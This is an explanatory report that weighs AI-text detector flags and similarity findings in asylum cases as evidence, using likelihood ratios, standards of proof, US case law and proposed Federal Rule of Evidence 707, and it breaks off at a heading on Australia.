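US law has three main standards of proof. Most civil cases require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the claim is more likely than not to be true, and many universities use the same standard for discipline. Some civil matters require clear and convincing evidence, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts have not attached fixed percentages to the two higher standards, so the 75% and 95% below are illustrative. The last two columns show how common AI use must be for a flag alone to meet each standard.

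| Standard | Probability required | Base rate needed if LR is 112 | Base rate needed if LR is 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance | Over 50% | 0.9% | 12% |
| Clear and convincing | 75% | 2.6% | 29% |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 95% | 14% | 72% |

The ratio of 7.5 assumes a false-positive rate of 12%, which can happen when "mixed" labels count as flags. At a base rate of 1%, the stronger flag barely meets the preponderance standard, but if a university punished everyone it flagged, about 47 in every 100 people punished would be innocent.

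These standards protect people from accusations that someone else has to prove. Asylum applicants, however, must prove their own claims. An officer can refuse a claim if a flag leaves them unpersuaded, even without finding that the applicant probably copied anything. A weak flag could therefore do more harm in an asylum case than a strong one in a university hearing.

### Why a ratio may not carry over

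A flag's likelihood ratio depends on the innocent explanation it is tested against. Suppose the dispute is whether a student used AI to generate an essay or only to polish it. In Karr and colleagues' test, GPTZero flagged 84% of generated texts and 38% of polished ones, a ratio of about 2.2, so a flag would raise a 50% chance that AI generated the essay to 69%. Pangram's ratio is only 1.5. Both detectors would have far higher ratios if the alternative were that the student had no help.

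The weight of a similarity flag also depends on which alternative to copying is considered. Suppose an odd phrase appears in one of every 10,000 asylum statements, but in 80% of those typed by a particular preparer. If one applicant copied another, the phrase would almost certainly appear in both statements. The match is therefore about 10,000 times as likely under copying as under coincidence, but only 1.25 times as likely under copying as under a shared preparer. An officer who cites only the first figure may be rebutting an explanation the applicant never offered.

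A detector's likelihood ratio, which is its true positive rate divided by its false positive rate, also changes with the population. Since the true positive rate can't exceed 100%, the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the false positive rate. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, the open Pangram model flagged 4.5% of older English-only pages and 28.5% of older bilingual ones. If all those flags were wrong, its ratio could be at most 22 on the English-only pages and 3.5 on the bilingual ones. Which detector is better can also depend on the text. The open Pangram model had fewer false positives than Binoculars on .gov and .edu pages but more on .com pages.

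In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, the study of Kazakh text, one detector flagged 7.6% of human test passages at its default threshold and 10.3% of web text. Another flagged 81% of human passages and generally gave human text higher AI scores than machine text. A flag from such a detector could have a likelihood ratio below 1, which would make it evidence that a person wrote the text.

The detection rate can change as well. Hao trained detectors on exam essays from one OpenAI model at a time and tested them on essays from the others. Detectors trained on essays from GPT-4 or one of several successors worked well on essays from the other models in that group but performed poorly on essays from GPT-5 and o4-mini. A detector trained on essays from all the models worked well on each of them. So a ratio measured before a new chatbot's release may be too high for people who use that chatbot, until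 the vendor retrains the detector.

### The argument from flag to penalty

Even a very high ratio supports only part of the case for a penalty. An official who penalizes someone because of a flag relies on four premises:

1. The flag is right about this text.
2. The person produced the text in the way alleged.
3. Doing so broke a rule that the person knew.
4. The breach bears on what the official is deciding.

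*Who Wrote This?* describes a similar chain of inferences, from statistical resemblance to a type of source, then to one person's actions, and then to a breach of the rules. Each step needs further evidence or assumptions, and a detector can help with only the first one or two.

A detector's low average error rate may not apply to a particular writer, because some people's honest style may resemble AI output. An institution can check by running the detector on work that the person wrote before ChatGPT or under supervision, using samples similar in length and genre to the disputed text. If the detector clears five such samples, this objection to relying on the flag becomes much weaker. A detector that would flag 75% of the person's honest writing has about a one in a thousand chance of clearing all five, assuming its errors are independent.

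A flag can be right about the wording but mislead readers about how it was produced, as when someone used a chatbot to translate or a preparer filled in a template. It is reasonable to ask a student to explain a flagged essay written last week, because the student knows how it was written. It is much less reasonable to ask this of an asylum applicant who can't read English and never saw how the preparer worked. The applicant's failure to explain a match may be equally likely whether the story is true or false, which would give that failure a likelihood ratio of 1.

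Even under an explicit rule, like the attestation in the admissions study, an applicant can say they didn't realize that a grammar tool counted. The program could answer that applicants were free to ask, and that excusing the mistake would be unfair to those who went without help. This answer is much weaker if the rule is vague. In asylum cases, applicants are allowed to have someone else prepare the form, so shared wording does not in itself break a rule, though a false statement does.

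Whether the breach matters depends on the purpose of the text. An admissions essay serves partly as a sample of the applicant's writing, and Isley and colleagues observe that AI weakens the connection between the essay and the applicant's unaided ability. AI use is therefore directly relevant to the decision. A grant application mainly describes proposed research, and reviewers can learn little from AI wording about whether the experiment would work, though the wording may still break a rule on originality.

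An asylum officer has to decide whether someone suffered persecution or has good reason to fear it. A borrowed phrase does not show that the persecution did not happen. A person who copies another applicant's words may also invent events, but how strongly copying suggests invention depends on how often truthful applicants borrow, which nobody appears to have measured. Suppose borrowed phrases appear in 60% of invented claims and 40% of true ones. They are then only 1.5 times as common in invented claims. If a borrowed injury that the applicant never suffered appears in 20% of invented claims and 1% of true ones, it is 20 times as common in invented claims. With these figures, officers have much better reason to doubt an applicant who borrowed an event than one who borrowed a sentence.

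Uncertainty also accumulates across premises. If each of the four premises has a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. An official who is fairly confident of each premise could therefore be wrong about the penalty in about a third of cases.

### What a person can check

The official and the accused person can both compare a similarity match with its source and argue about why they overlap. An AI-authorship flag usually provides nothing to compare the text with. Highlighted sentences only show where the software gave high scores, and a student who points out that the sentences are ordinary has not refuted the score.

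Standardized tests are a partial exception. The tool Hao describes searches a pool of perhaps 200 AI essays on each question for overlapping passages, which people can then inspect. It works only when there are few questions and the tester knows them in advance. Like other similarity measures, it can also match wording that essays share for innocent reasons. In Hao's illustration, both essays refer to beginners and experts making "important contributions", a phrase that evidently comes from the exam question.

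A text match is easier to inspect than an AI-authorship flag, but that doesn't make it stronger evidence of wrongdoing. A flag from a well-tested detector set to a strict threshold may be better evidence of AI wording than a 25% match is of copying.

### When two detectors agree

If two detectors made independent errors and each had a ratio of 112, two flags would have a combined ratio of about 12,700. The probability in the earlier example would rise from 1% to over 99%. If the second detector always gave the same result as the first, its flag would add nothing and the probability would stay at 53%.

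The second flag's ratio has to take the first into account:

LR of second flag = Pr[second flags | AI text that the first flagged] / Pr[second flags | human text that the first flagged]

Suppose the second detector flags 95% of the AI essays that the first one flagged and 30% of the human essays that the first one wrongly flagged. Its likelihood ratio is 3.2, so a flag from both detectors raises the probability that an essay is AI-written from 53% to 78%. Vendors rarely publish these figures, because they usually test their own products alone. The institution would need to run both detectors on the same human texts and count how often both wrongly flag the same text.

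Disagreement between detectors is evidence too. In Orion Newby's case, one detector flagged the essay and two cleared it. If all three detectors were as good as the one in the example and made independent errors, the combined ratio would be 112 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 1.1, so the clear results would almost cancel the flag. If the other two detectors instead missed half of all AI text, the combined ratio would be about 29, and the clear results would weaken the flag much less. A university therefore can't judge conflicting results without knowing how often each product misses AI text.

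If neither of two detectors flags a text, the second result may add little evidence to the first, since the detectors in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* tended to miss the same AI text.

### Evidence from outside the flag

Evidence about how the person wrote the text or what they know about it is better corroboration. Like a flag, its value depends on how often honest people would produce it compared with dishonest people.

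**Drafts and version history.** People composing a text usually pause, type in bursts, and go back to revise. According to Hao, these patterns are largely missing or altered when someone pastes in or retypes an AI essay, and studies have found that keystroke records help distinguish authentic writing from copying. This method works best in supervised tests, where the software records every keystroke.

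A history of drafts may help an innocent person more than the lack of one hurts. Suppose 70% of honest students can produce a detailed history, compared with 10% of those who submitted AI text. Producing one then has a likelihood ratio of 1/7, which lowers the probability of AI authorship after the flag from 53% to 14%. Failing to produce one has a ratio of 90/30, or 3, which raises it from 53% to 77%. People can fake drafts, and chatbots can help them. Many honest people also write in one sitting or save over earlier versions, and an asylum applicant who told their story to an interpreter may never have had a draft.

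*Who Wrote This?* compares a detector with the questioner in Alan Turing's imitation game, who tries to tell a person from a machine through written conversation. The questioner can base each question on the previous answer, while a detector has only the finished text. An instructor could ask the student why they chose an example, where a quotation came from, or whether the argument holds in a new case.

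When an instructor questions a student about a flagged essay, good answers show understanding, which may be what the course is meant to assess, but they are weaker evidence of who chose the words. A student who studied an AI-written essay carefully might explain it well, while an honest student might do badly because of nerves, limited spoken English or the months since they wrote it.

Language models sometimes cite articles that don't exist, with plausible authors and titles. Anyone can check by looking for the article. People also get references wrong, but they usually garble a real one, so a wholly invented article with a realistic journal and page numbers is strong evidence of AI use somewhere in the work. It doesn't show that AI wrote the prose, since the student may have asked a chatbot only for sources. Citing a work that doesn't exist is usually a fault in itself, so the university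 may not need to settle who wrote the rest. Real references are only weak evidence against AI use, because a chatbot with a search tool can find them too.

**Expert readers.** Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested readers on 300 nonfiction articles, half written by people and half by AI. Five readers who often used language models for writing judged all 300, and four with little such experience judged 60. In some later tests, the researchers paraphrased or "humanized" the AI articles to disguise them.

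| Reader | AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced readers, average | 57% | 52% | 1.1 |
| Expert 1 | 97% | 7% | 14.5 |
| Expert 2 | 88% | 12% | 7 |
| Expert 3 | 59% | 2% | 30 |
| Expert 4 | 97% | 6% | 16 |
| Expert 5 | 93% | 1% | 70 |
| Majority of the five experts | 99% | 0% | About 50 or more |

The majority vote misclassified one of the 300 articles. It flagged none of the 150 human articles, but with a sample of that size the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 2%, so the ratio in the table could be as low as 50. Pangram, the best detector in the test, performed about as well as the vote.

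A single expert is much less reliable than the panel. Expert 3 caught none of the 30 "humanized" articles, and Expert 2 wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one round. The inexperienced readers did little better than chance but rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5, close to the experts' 4.4. These readers tended to treat neutral tone and "fancy" words as signs of AI, which could count against anyone who has learned formal English. The admissions officers in the study by Isley and colleagues did better than chance but far worse than the expert panel.

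The human articles came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and the AI models date from 2024. The panel might do worse on student essays, asylum statements or text from current models. Expert readers can at least explain their judgments. The panel often cited words such as "crucial" and "testament", and a student could respond by showing the same words in their older work. But if a detector responds to the same words, the reader and the detector may make the same mistakes. A university that wants a second opinion should get the reader's judgment before revealing the detector's score, and mix the disputed essay with others.

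### Whether a court would admit a flag

Before a jury in a US federal court hears technical evidence, a judge decides whether the expert's method is reliable enough. This rule comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999) extended. Mikros lists the main factors: whether the method is testable, whether it has been peer reviewed, its error rate, the standards that control its use, and its acceptance among specialists.

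The leading AI detectors would do reasonably well on testing and error rates, at least for the kinds of text that researchers have studied. They would do worse on controlling standards, since a vendor can update the software after it has been tested and each customer can choose which labels count. Mikros doubts that current detection methods meet the test, citing errors on non-native writing and tricks such as replacing letters with look-alikes. The criticism about non-native writing is weaker for the best commercial products than it was for the detectors of 2023. An asylum similarity tool with no published error rate would have much more trouble meeting the test.

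These rules cover a tool that an expert relies on, but they don't clearly cover one whose output an ordinary witness presents. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), no evidence rule squarely prevents this.

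Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would fill the gap by requiring such output to meet the same reliability standards as expert testimony. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, published a version for comment in August 2025. In May 2026 it decided not to recommend the rule for now and revised it for further study. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party offering the evidence would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

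Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether the system was tested in similar circumstances, and whether anyone can reproduce the output. They should also consider whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system. A university that offered a Turnitin score from an older version of the software could struggle to show that the score is reproducible.

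The rule is not in force and may never be. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said it could not take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled an October 2026 symposium on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

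Bellin proposes treating AI output as hearsay instead. Witnesses generally can't repeat in court what another person told them, and Bellin would extend this rule to what an AI told them, with exceptions for reliable statements. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules considers hearsay law a poor fit because the remedy it offers is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin could answer that hearsay law's exceptions admit reliable statements without cross-examination.

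Either reform would have limited reach. The Federal Rules of Evidence don't govern university hearings, admissions decisions or immigration courts, where most of these flags appear. Even in federal court, admitting a flag would mean only that the judge found the method reliable enough for a jury to consider, and the jury could still give it little weight.

### Three positions on using flags

People who accept the same likelihood ratio can still disagree about what to do with a flag, because they weigh the two possible mistakes differently. If C_w is the harm of acting against an innocent person and C_m is the harm of failing to act against someone who broke the rule, acting does less expected harm than not acting when the probability of a violation, p, satisfies

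p > C_w / (C_w + C_m)

If a wrong penalty is ten times as bad as a missed violation, a penalty is justified only when the probability of a violation exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. If a needless inquiry is a tenth as bad as a missed violation, an inquiry is justified when that probability exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. A flag that leaves a 53% probability would therefore justify an inquiry but not a penalty.

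The best case for banning flags entirely is that people can't be relied on to treat them as weak evidence. A score of 98% looks like a finding of guilt, and an instructor who has seen it may take any hesitation by the student as confirmation. Accused students also can't examine an AI score the way they could examine a text match, and people who disguise AI text well escape detection. Universities can get better evidence from supervised writing and oral exams, which provide new observations of every student without accusing anyone.

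A ban on detectors would not end suspicion, because readers would still guess. Inexperienced readers in the study by Russell and colleagues wrongly flagged about half of the human-written articles. The admissions office that Isley and colleagues studied ran no detector, yet applicants with AI-written essays still appeared to face a penalty. Hao argues that calls for a ban relied heavily on one small study of non-native writers, and compares detectors with cars, which societies regulate rather than ban despite accidents. The comparison is less persuasive for asylum software, since nobody has published its error rate.

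**Flags should only open an inquiry.** Supporters of this position can accept that a flag is useful evidence without letting it decide the case. A busy office uses the flag to choose where to look, then gets evidence about the individual from drafts, questions or the matching source. This approach also suits investigations of asylum preparers, where a cluster of similar statements can be a useful lead.

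If a flag may prompt an inquiry but not count as proof, the inquiry may still find nothing either way. An official who then relies on the flag is treating it as proof. The rule works only if officials close cases that rest on the flag alone. This lets some violators go, and the inquiry still burdens honest people, especially an asylum applicant who waits months for a second interview.

The case for treating a very accurate detector's flag as sufficient evidence is strongest where AI use is common, the rule is explicit and no better evidence exists. With the 62% base rate estimated for the 2025 applicants, a likelihood ratio of 112 gives a 99.5% probability that a flagged applicant used AI. Institutions act on eyewitness accounts, which are rarely that reliable. If the program ignored such flags, applicants who obeyed the rule would lose places to those who broke it.

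That figure depends on a false-positive rate measured on essays from before ChatGPT and on an assumed detection rate. Even if the figure is right, about 30 of 10,000 applicants would be wrongly flagged, each with a score they have no way to refute. A mild, reversible consequence, such as asking for a new essay under supervision, would limit the harm to them, but expulsion or refusal of asylum would not. For asylum, the argument fails regardless of the penalty's severity, because even a perfect detector of copied or AI-written words can't determine whether the persecution happened.

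## Similar statements in asylum cases: notice, explanation and the whole record

US immigration courts use the term "inter-proceeding similarities" for resemblances between statements filed in separate asylum cases. A judge may count them against an applicant, but only after showing the applicant what matches and hearing an explanation. This rule comes from decisions in 2007 and 2015. In those cases, a person rather than software appears to have noticed the resemblance. More recently, appeals judges have disagreed about whether similar events are enough or the wording must match too.

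### Why credibility often decides a claim

Asylum applicants must prove their own claims and often have no documents, so US law lets them win on testimony alone if it is credible, persuasive and specific. Under the REAL ID Act of 2005, judges don't have to presume an applicant is truthful. They may consider the applicant's manner, the plausibility of the story and any inaccuracy, even one that has little to do with the persecution.

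An adverse credibility finding usually ends the case because little other evidence remains. In *Singh v. Bondi* (2025), an Indian man, Gurparas Singh, had affidavits from a doctor who treated him and a farmer who rescued him, and a letter from his father. The immigration judge disbelieved Singh and found that this evidence could not establish his claim without his own testimony. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, agreed. Singh also lost his claim under the Convention Against Torture, which required him to show that he would more likely than not be tortured in India.

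Appeals seldom overturn such a finding. A federal court must accept the agency's view of the facts unless any reasonable adjudicator would have to disagree. It can more freely correct legal errors, including unfair procedures, so the procedure at the first hearing matters a great deal.

Applicants can still lose on appeal after a judge finds them credible. In *Matter of R-A-U-* (2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals overturned a finding that a Moroccan applicant was credible, citing inconsistencies and omissions. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *BIA and AG Precedents Since January 2025*, a running table of published decisions, lists other 2026 cases in which the Board rejected favorable credibility findings. These cases involved problems within one applicant's evidence, but the Board could also overrule a judge who accepts an innocent explanation for similar statements.

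### Mei Chai Ye and the call for caution

In *Mei Chai Ye v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2007), a woman sought asylum because of China's family planning policies. After she testified, the immigration judge noticed a strong resemblance to testimony in another case. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) produced a redacted copy of the other application. The judge found 23 places where the two affidavits were strikingly similar in language and grammar, with the identical portions in the same order. He postponed the hearing so she could respond, then rejected her explanations and her claim.

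The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, upheld the decision but warned about the method, because people can fairly be asked why their own statements conflict but may know nothing about a stranger's. The court listed the four innocent explanations that asylum officers now learn in training, such as a shared template. But it accepted the judge's view that these two affidavits were too alike, in form and detail, to come from honest people filling in a template.

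The court praised the judge's care and said it would be much more skeptical of a less rigorous comparison. It urged the Board to write guidelines but did not impose a fixed procedure.

The case also exposed a problem for applicants with similar statements who share a lawyer. One attorney had represented both people and later withdrew because of a potential conflict of interest. A lawyer whose office wrote both statements may be the best witness to an innocent reason for the similarity, but explaining it could mean admitting to careless work or accusing another client of copying.

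### The three steps in Matter of R-K-K-

The Board of Immigration Appeals adopted guidelines eight years later in *Matter of R-K-K-*, the case of the two brothers from India. An immigration judge who relies on similarities must take three steps on the record, so that a higher court can check them:

1. **Notice.** The judge identifies the significant similarities, gives the applicant copies of the statements, and explains how the resemblance seems to undermine the claim.
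2. **A chance to explain.** The applicant gets a reasonable opportunity to answer. The judge may postpone the hearing so that the applicant can gather evidence.
3. **The whole record.** The judge considers whether all the evidence, taken together, adequately explains the similarities.

No minimum number of matches is required. Many passages that describe the same kind of incident in the same wording can raise doubts, especially if both statements include unnecessary details. A few matches can be enough if they are distinctive. The Board's example was *Dehonzai v. Holder* (2011), in which an applicant described a beating with a bundle of wires attached to a tennis ball. His cousin's account, in an Amnesty International report, was almost identical.

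The brothers' statements shared much more than the misspelled "believe" and the unexplained "we". Both said that remembering the first arrest made them "start shivering". Both described arrests at the same times of the evening, although the arrests were years apart. Both also said they had refused to sign a blank paper and that their father had paid a bribe. The later claim had gaps in its spacing, as if someone had deleted words from the earlier statement.

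The applicant blamed the transcriber's "flair for words and syntax". The judge gave him about three months to find the transcriber and offered to reopen the record if he later obtained more evidence. The applicant never produced the transcriber's testimony. His brother first testified that the transcriber had worked from the applicant's written account in Hindi, then said there had been only an oral account. The judge did not believe the brother's explanation for the change, and the Board found no clear error in the decision to reject the claim.

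A transcriber could have caused the spacing gaps by typing over the older file, so the gaps don't show that the applicant knew about the copying. Style doesn't explain the matching arrest times and blank papers so easily, although police may repeat their methods. The conflicting testimony about how the statement was prepared made the innocent explanation harder to believe, and that testimony emerged only because the judge had given the applicant a chance to explain.

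### When only the events match

Jaswinder Singh, a farmer from Punjab, said that members of India's Congress Party had attacked him twice in 2017 because he supported the Mann Party, which campaigns for a separate Sikh state. At the end of his hearing, the immigration judge said the case seemed to mirror many others from the region and asked for evidence of this. The government submitted 20 redacted declarations by other Indian applicants. It also made a chart with columns such as "Respondent hanging posters", "Police refuse complaint" and "Family sends them to USA", and checkmarks showing which declarations shared each feature.

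In *Singh v. Garland* (2024), the immigration judge disbelieved Singh, and the Board upheld the finding. The Ninth Circuit ruled two to one that the agency had misapplied *Matter of R-K-K-*. The government had conceded that Singh's wording and structure differed substantially from the other declarations, and the court held that broad similarities between events can't support an adverse credibility finding by themselves.

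Truthful asylum claims can resemble each other because persecution is often systematic. Asylum law lets applicants rely on a "pattern or practice" of persecution against their group. If a party's supporters regularly beat their rivals and the police refuse to help, truthful victims will tell similar stories. Treating that similarity as a sign of lying would penalize people for belonging to a widely persecuted group.

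The court also questioned how the government had chosen and compared the declarations. If officials had looked at 100 and found 80 completely different, the remaining 20 would be weak evidence against Singh. Some columns split one event in two, listing an attempt to recruit the applicant separately from his refusal. Others described things found in almost any asylum claim. Only three of the 20 declarations involved Congress Party attacks on Mann Party members. The judge also did not discuss details particular to Singh, such as the stitches he needed.

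Singh had supporting declarations from his father, a neighbor, witnesses to an attack and local leaders. The judge agreed that the declarations were consistent with Singh's testimony but objected that they did not explain why it resembled the other cases. But a witness to the attack can't be expected to know why 20 strangers described similar attacks.

Judge N. Randy Smith, in dissent, argued that the majority had broken a distinctive story into ordinary details. The immigration judge counted 23 similarities, and the events happened in essentially the same order. All 20 other applicants described exactly two attacks, the first while they were hanging posters and the second after a party event, with strangers helping them both times.

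This argument has some force, but the order of events is weaker evidence than it seems from a count of 23. A person sees a doctor after a beating and can refuse an offer only after someone makes it. The number of attacks and the repeated rescues are harder to explain that way. But the government selected these 20 declarations, possibly for those features, so their similarity doesn't show how unusual the story was.

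The appeals court sent the case back for a new credibility decision and reconsideration of whether Singh could live safely elsewhere in India. It did not find that he was telling the truth.

### When the wording matches too

Five months later, the Ninth Circuit upheld the finding against Gurparas Singh, another Mann Party supporter, who said that members of a rival party had threatened him once and beaten him another time. DHS had submitted six redacted declarations that told a similar story and a seventh, from another client of Singh's lawyer, that had extensive wording identical to his. The seventh declaration and Singh's both included the sentence "I received treatment from my village doctor for my injuries", and both said that the opposing party's "goons" would kill the writer if he returned.

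Singh wrote that he could not move to "any other part", while the other applicant wrote "any other party", apparently a typing error. This difference also suggests that one text was copied from the other or that both came from a common template, rather than that two people independently chose the same words.

The court also relied on similarities in details that the claims did not need. The applicants were always hanging posters in a nearby village rather than their own, and most were rescued by farmers. The court reasoned that a common pattern of persecution would not explain the match in rescuers, because a rescuer's occupation has nothing to do with how the persecutors operate. But in a farming region, people working near a road are quite likely to be farmers. The repeated detail about the nearby village is somewhat harder to dismiss.

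The immigration judge gave Singh's lawyer nearly three weeks to study the declarations, then asked about them at a second hearing. The lawyer argued that the accounts were alike because the ruling party and the police behaved this way. He also pointed out that some similarities involved another of his clients. The judge replied that several of the matching declarations came from people the lawyer did not represent.

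That answers the suggestion that one law office accounts for the whole pattern, but it is a weaker answer for the identical sentences, because the most extensive copying was between two clients of the same lawyer. The appeals court explained at length why coincidence and similar experiences did not adequately explain the similarities, but it did not examine whether the office could have used the same stock sentences to write up two true accounts. Under its deferential standard of review, the court only had to decide whether the judge's conclusion was reasonable.

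| Case | What matched | Chance to answer | Result on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mei Chai Ye* | 23 passages similar in language and grammar, with identical portions in the same order | Postponed hearings | Finding upheld |
| *Matter of R-K-K-* | Near-verbatim passages, errors and many events | About three months to find the transcriber | Finding upheld |
| *Singh v. Garland* | Events, but not wording | Written arguments and more evidence, but other applicants' identifying details were hidden | Sent back |
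| *Singh v. Bondi* | Events, unnecessary details and some identical sentences | Nearly three weeks | Finding upheld |

Outcomes have also differed in other cases. A reviewing court sent *Di Wang* (2022) back, but the finding in *Gjuraj* (2023) stood after the applicant had 60 days to respond.

Gurparas Singh lost his asylum claim, and the immigration judge also found that he had knowingly filed a frivolous application, which can permanently bar a person from immigration benefits. Such a finding requires a warning about the consequences, a specific finding that the applicant acted knowingly, proof by a preponderance of the evidence, and a chance for the applicant to account for the problems. The appeals court found that the judge had met all four requirements.

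The similarities supported both findings, but they are less direct evidence of what Singh knew. An applicant who can't read English may not know that a preparer inserted someone else's sentences. But Singh confirmed at the hearing that his application was true and complete, and he testified to the same two incidents, so the case against him included more than the written wording.

### Whether identical wording should be necessary

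All three judges in Gurparas Singh's case joined a separate opinion arguing that *Singh v. Garland* was wrong. Judge Daniel Bress wrote that copied language is one sign of a false claim but should not be a requirement. *Matter of R-K-K-* mentions "unique factual circumstances" as an alternative to distinctive language. In his view, *Singh v. Garland* protects people who tell an uncannily similar story without copying its sentences.

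Chatbots can reword invented stories and put the same stock sentences into true ones. A strict wording requirement could therefore let more false claims through while still casting suspicion on some honest applicants.

Dropping the requirement would create a different problem. Similar wording usually suggests a common text, but similar events may mean only that many people suffered the same abuse. An unusual fact can still be good evidence of copying, as the tennis ball was in *Dehonzai*. The strength of that evidence depends on how often truthful people from the same place report the same fact, and a judge's memory of past cases is a poor measure of that. The judge in Gurparas Singh's case had 23 years of experience, but he had seen only the claims that reached his courtroom.

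Bress suggested that the Board could clarify its rule or that a larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges could reconsider *Singh v. Garland*. In 2026 the Board clarified *Matter of R-K-K-* in *Matter of V-S-A-*, but its official summary of the later decision covers access to other applicants' declarations, not whether wording must match.

### Access to other applicants' files

An applicant can't explain why their statement matches another without seeing the other statement. But disclosing that statement could endanger someone it names. With some exceptions, federal regulations also prohibit disclosing asylum records without the written consent of the applicant they concern.

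Confidentiality was not an obstacle in *Matter of R-K-K-* because the applicant's brother had waived it, so both sides could read his full declaration. The Board of Immigration Appeals expressly left open what procedure would be fair without a waiver.

In Jaswinder Singh's case, the government hid the other applicants' names and the dates and places of their attacks. The Ninth Circuit said this raised due process concerns, because Singh could not find out who the others were or explain why their accounts resembled his. The earlier cases had involved a brother, an alleged cousin and a client of the same lawyer, so those applicants had a starting point for explaining the similarities.

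According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the Board held in *Matter of V-S-A-* that removing identifying information sufficiently protects the other applicants' privacy and satisfies the confidentiality regulation. It also held that a judge may consider their declarations without making those applicants available for cross-examination.

Redacting other applicants' declarations to protect their privacy can leave the person accused of copying unable to respond. That person would need to know when the other applicant filed to show that the other applicant copied them, or whether the same interpreter worked on both cases to blame the interpreter. A redacted declaration may omit both facts, and without cross-examination the accused applicant may have no way to ask about them.

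The decision therefore resolves the privacy question more clearly than the fairness question. The Board can reinterpret its own procedure, but it can't overrule a federal appeals court on what constitutional due process requires, so an applicant in the nine states of the Ninth Circuit can still argue that redaction made a fair answer impossible. The strength of that argument should depend on what was redacted. A missing name may matter little if the applicant knows who prepared both statements, but it may matter a great deal if every clue to a common source is gone.

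### Applicants without lawyers

The three steps are much harder to use without a lawyer, and the government generally doesn't provide one in immigration court. An applicant who can't read English needs a translator to see that two English sentences match. Translation can also hide evidence, such as a repeated spelling mistake that is lost when someone reads the sentences aloud in Punjabi.

Gurparas Singh's lawyer received the declarations, studied them and answered the judge's questions. An applicant without a lawyer would have had to do the same within three weeks, while also looking for a preparer who might not want to be found. People in detention would find it even harder to contact a preparer or search for old drafts.

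The Board has also limited how much extra time applicants can expect. In *Matter of A-K-R-* (2026), it upheld an immigration judge's refusal to give someone another postponement to look for a lawyer. It held that the only fixed waiting period needed to protect access to counsel is the ten days between the notice that starts the case and the first hearing. That decision did not concern similar statements, and *Matter of R-K-K-* still requires a reasonable opportunity to explain them. But an applicant might have to use that opportunity without a lawyer's help.

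If an interpreter later admits to using stock sentences, the applicant can ask to reopen the case. But in *Matter of J-E-D-C-* (2026), the Board held that judges deciding such requests don't have to accept sworn statements as true, even when the statements aren't inherently unbelievable. The original hearing may therefore be the applicant's best chance to explain the similar wording.

### Whether the government must disclose a software match

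*Matter of R-K-K-* requires disclosure of the similarities a judge considers significant, but doesn't mention how the government found them. DHS could use a tool such as Asylum Text Analytics or its sentence-similarity model to find matching declarations, then submit only the declarations. The applicant could respond to the matching passages without learning that software had found them.

If DHS offered the similarity score itself as evidence, the applicant would have a better argument for disclosure. The Board's first step covers "documents or other evidence under consideration", which seems broad enough to include a score. But notice of the score alone would help little, because the applicant also needs the matching text.

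Even when an applicant has all the matching text, the size of the search affects what the matches prove. Suppose that any two true accounts from one region have a 50% chance of matching on each of ten independent features. A randomly chosen account then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the applicant's on all ten, so a search of 20,000 accounts would find about 20 complete matches even if nobody had copied anything. A judge who saw only those 20 declarations could easily think that coincidence was impossible.

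Real features aren't independent, and exact wording is much less likely to match by chance. But the example shows why an applicant may need to know how many statements the government searched and what it was looking for. The Ninth Circuit raised this problem in Jaswinder Singh's case but said in a footnote that it was not requiring the government to disclose its selection method. Smith argued in dissent that no legal authority supported such a requirement, and that 20 matching stories could still be relevant even if 80 others differed.

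They could be relevant, but a judge can't decide how relevant without knowing about the other 80. DHS could disclose the number of declarations it searched and its selection criteria without revealing anyone's identity. If it used software, the judge would also need to know the threshold for a match.

### Whether asylum officers must follow the steps

The Board wrote its three steps for immigration judges. Its published decisions generally bind DHS officers too, but a requirement to explain similarities on the record of a court hearing can't be applied in quite the same way at an asylum office. An officer who doubts a claim can often refer the applicant to immigration court without denying asylum, and a judge then considers the claim again.

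This later hearing may not provide enough protection, though the government could argue that it does. A referral can put someone into removal proceedings, and an officer's suspicion may shape the evidence that DHS later collects. If the officer never mentions the match, the applicant can't correct a simple mistake, such as the officer overlooking that two applicants are sisters who used the same interpreter.

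The asylum interview offered an informal way to do this because, as MALDEF explains, officers had to conduct it in a nonadversarial manner and "elicit all relevant and useful information" about eligibility. The July 2026 rule lets officers skip some interviews, so an applicant who isn't interviewed may first hear of the suspicion in court, or may never hear of it if DHS doesn't rely on it there.

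A referral doesn't always lead to a full hearing, either. In *Matter of G-R-B-* (2026), the Board held that judges may "pretermit" an asylum application, meaning reject it before that hearing, without a request from DHS. Judges must still follow *Matter of R-K-K-* when basing a credibility finding on similar statements, but an application rejected on another ground might never reach that stage.

Legal service providers have challenged the interview rule in federal court in Washington, D.C. According to Law360's *DOJ Says Groups Can't Halt Rule Skipping Asylum Interviews*, the government argues that the providers lack standing, meaning that the rule does not harm them in a way that lets them sue. If the court agrees, it could dismiss the challenge without deciding whether skipping the interview is fair.

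### Disclosure in Australia

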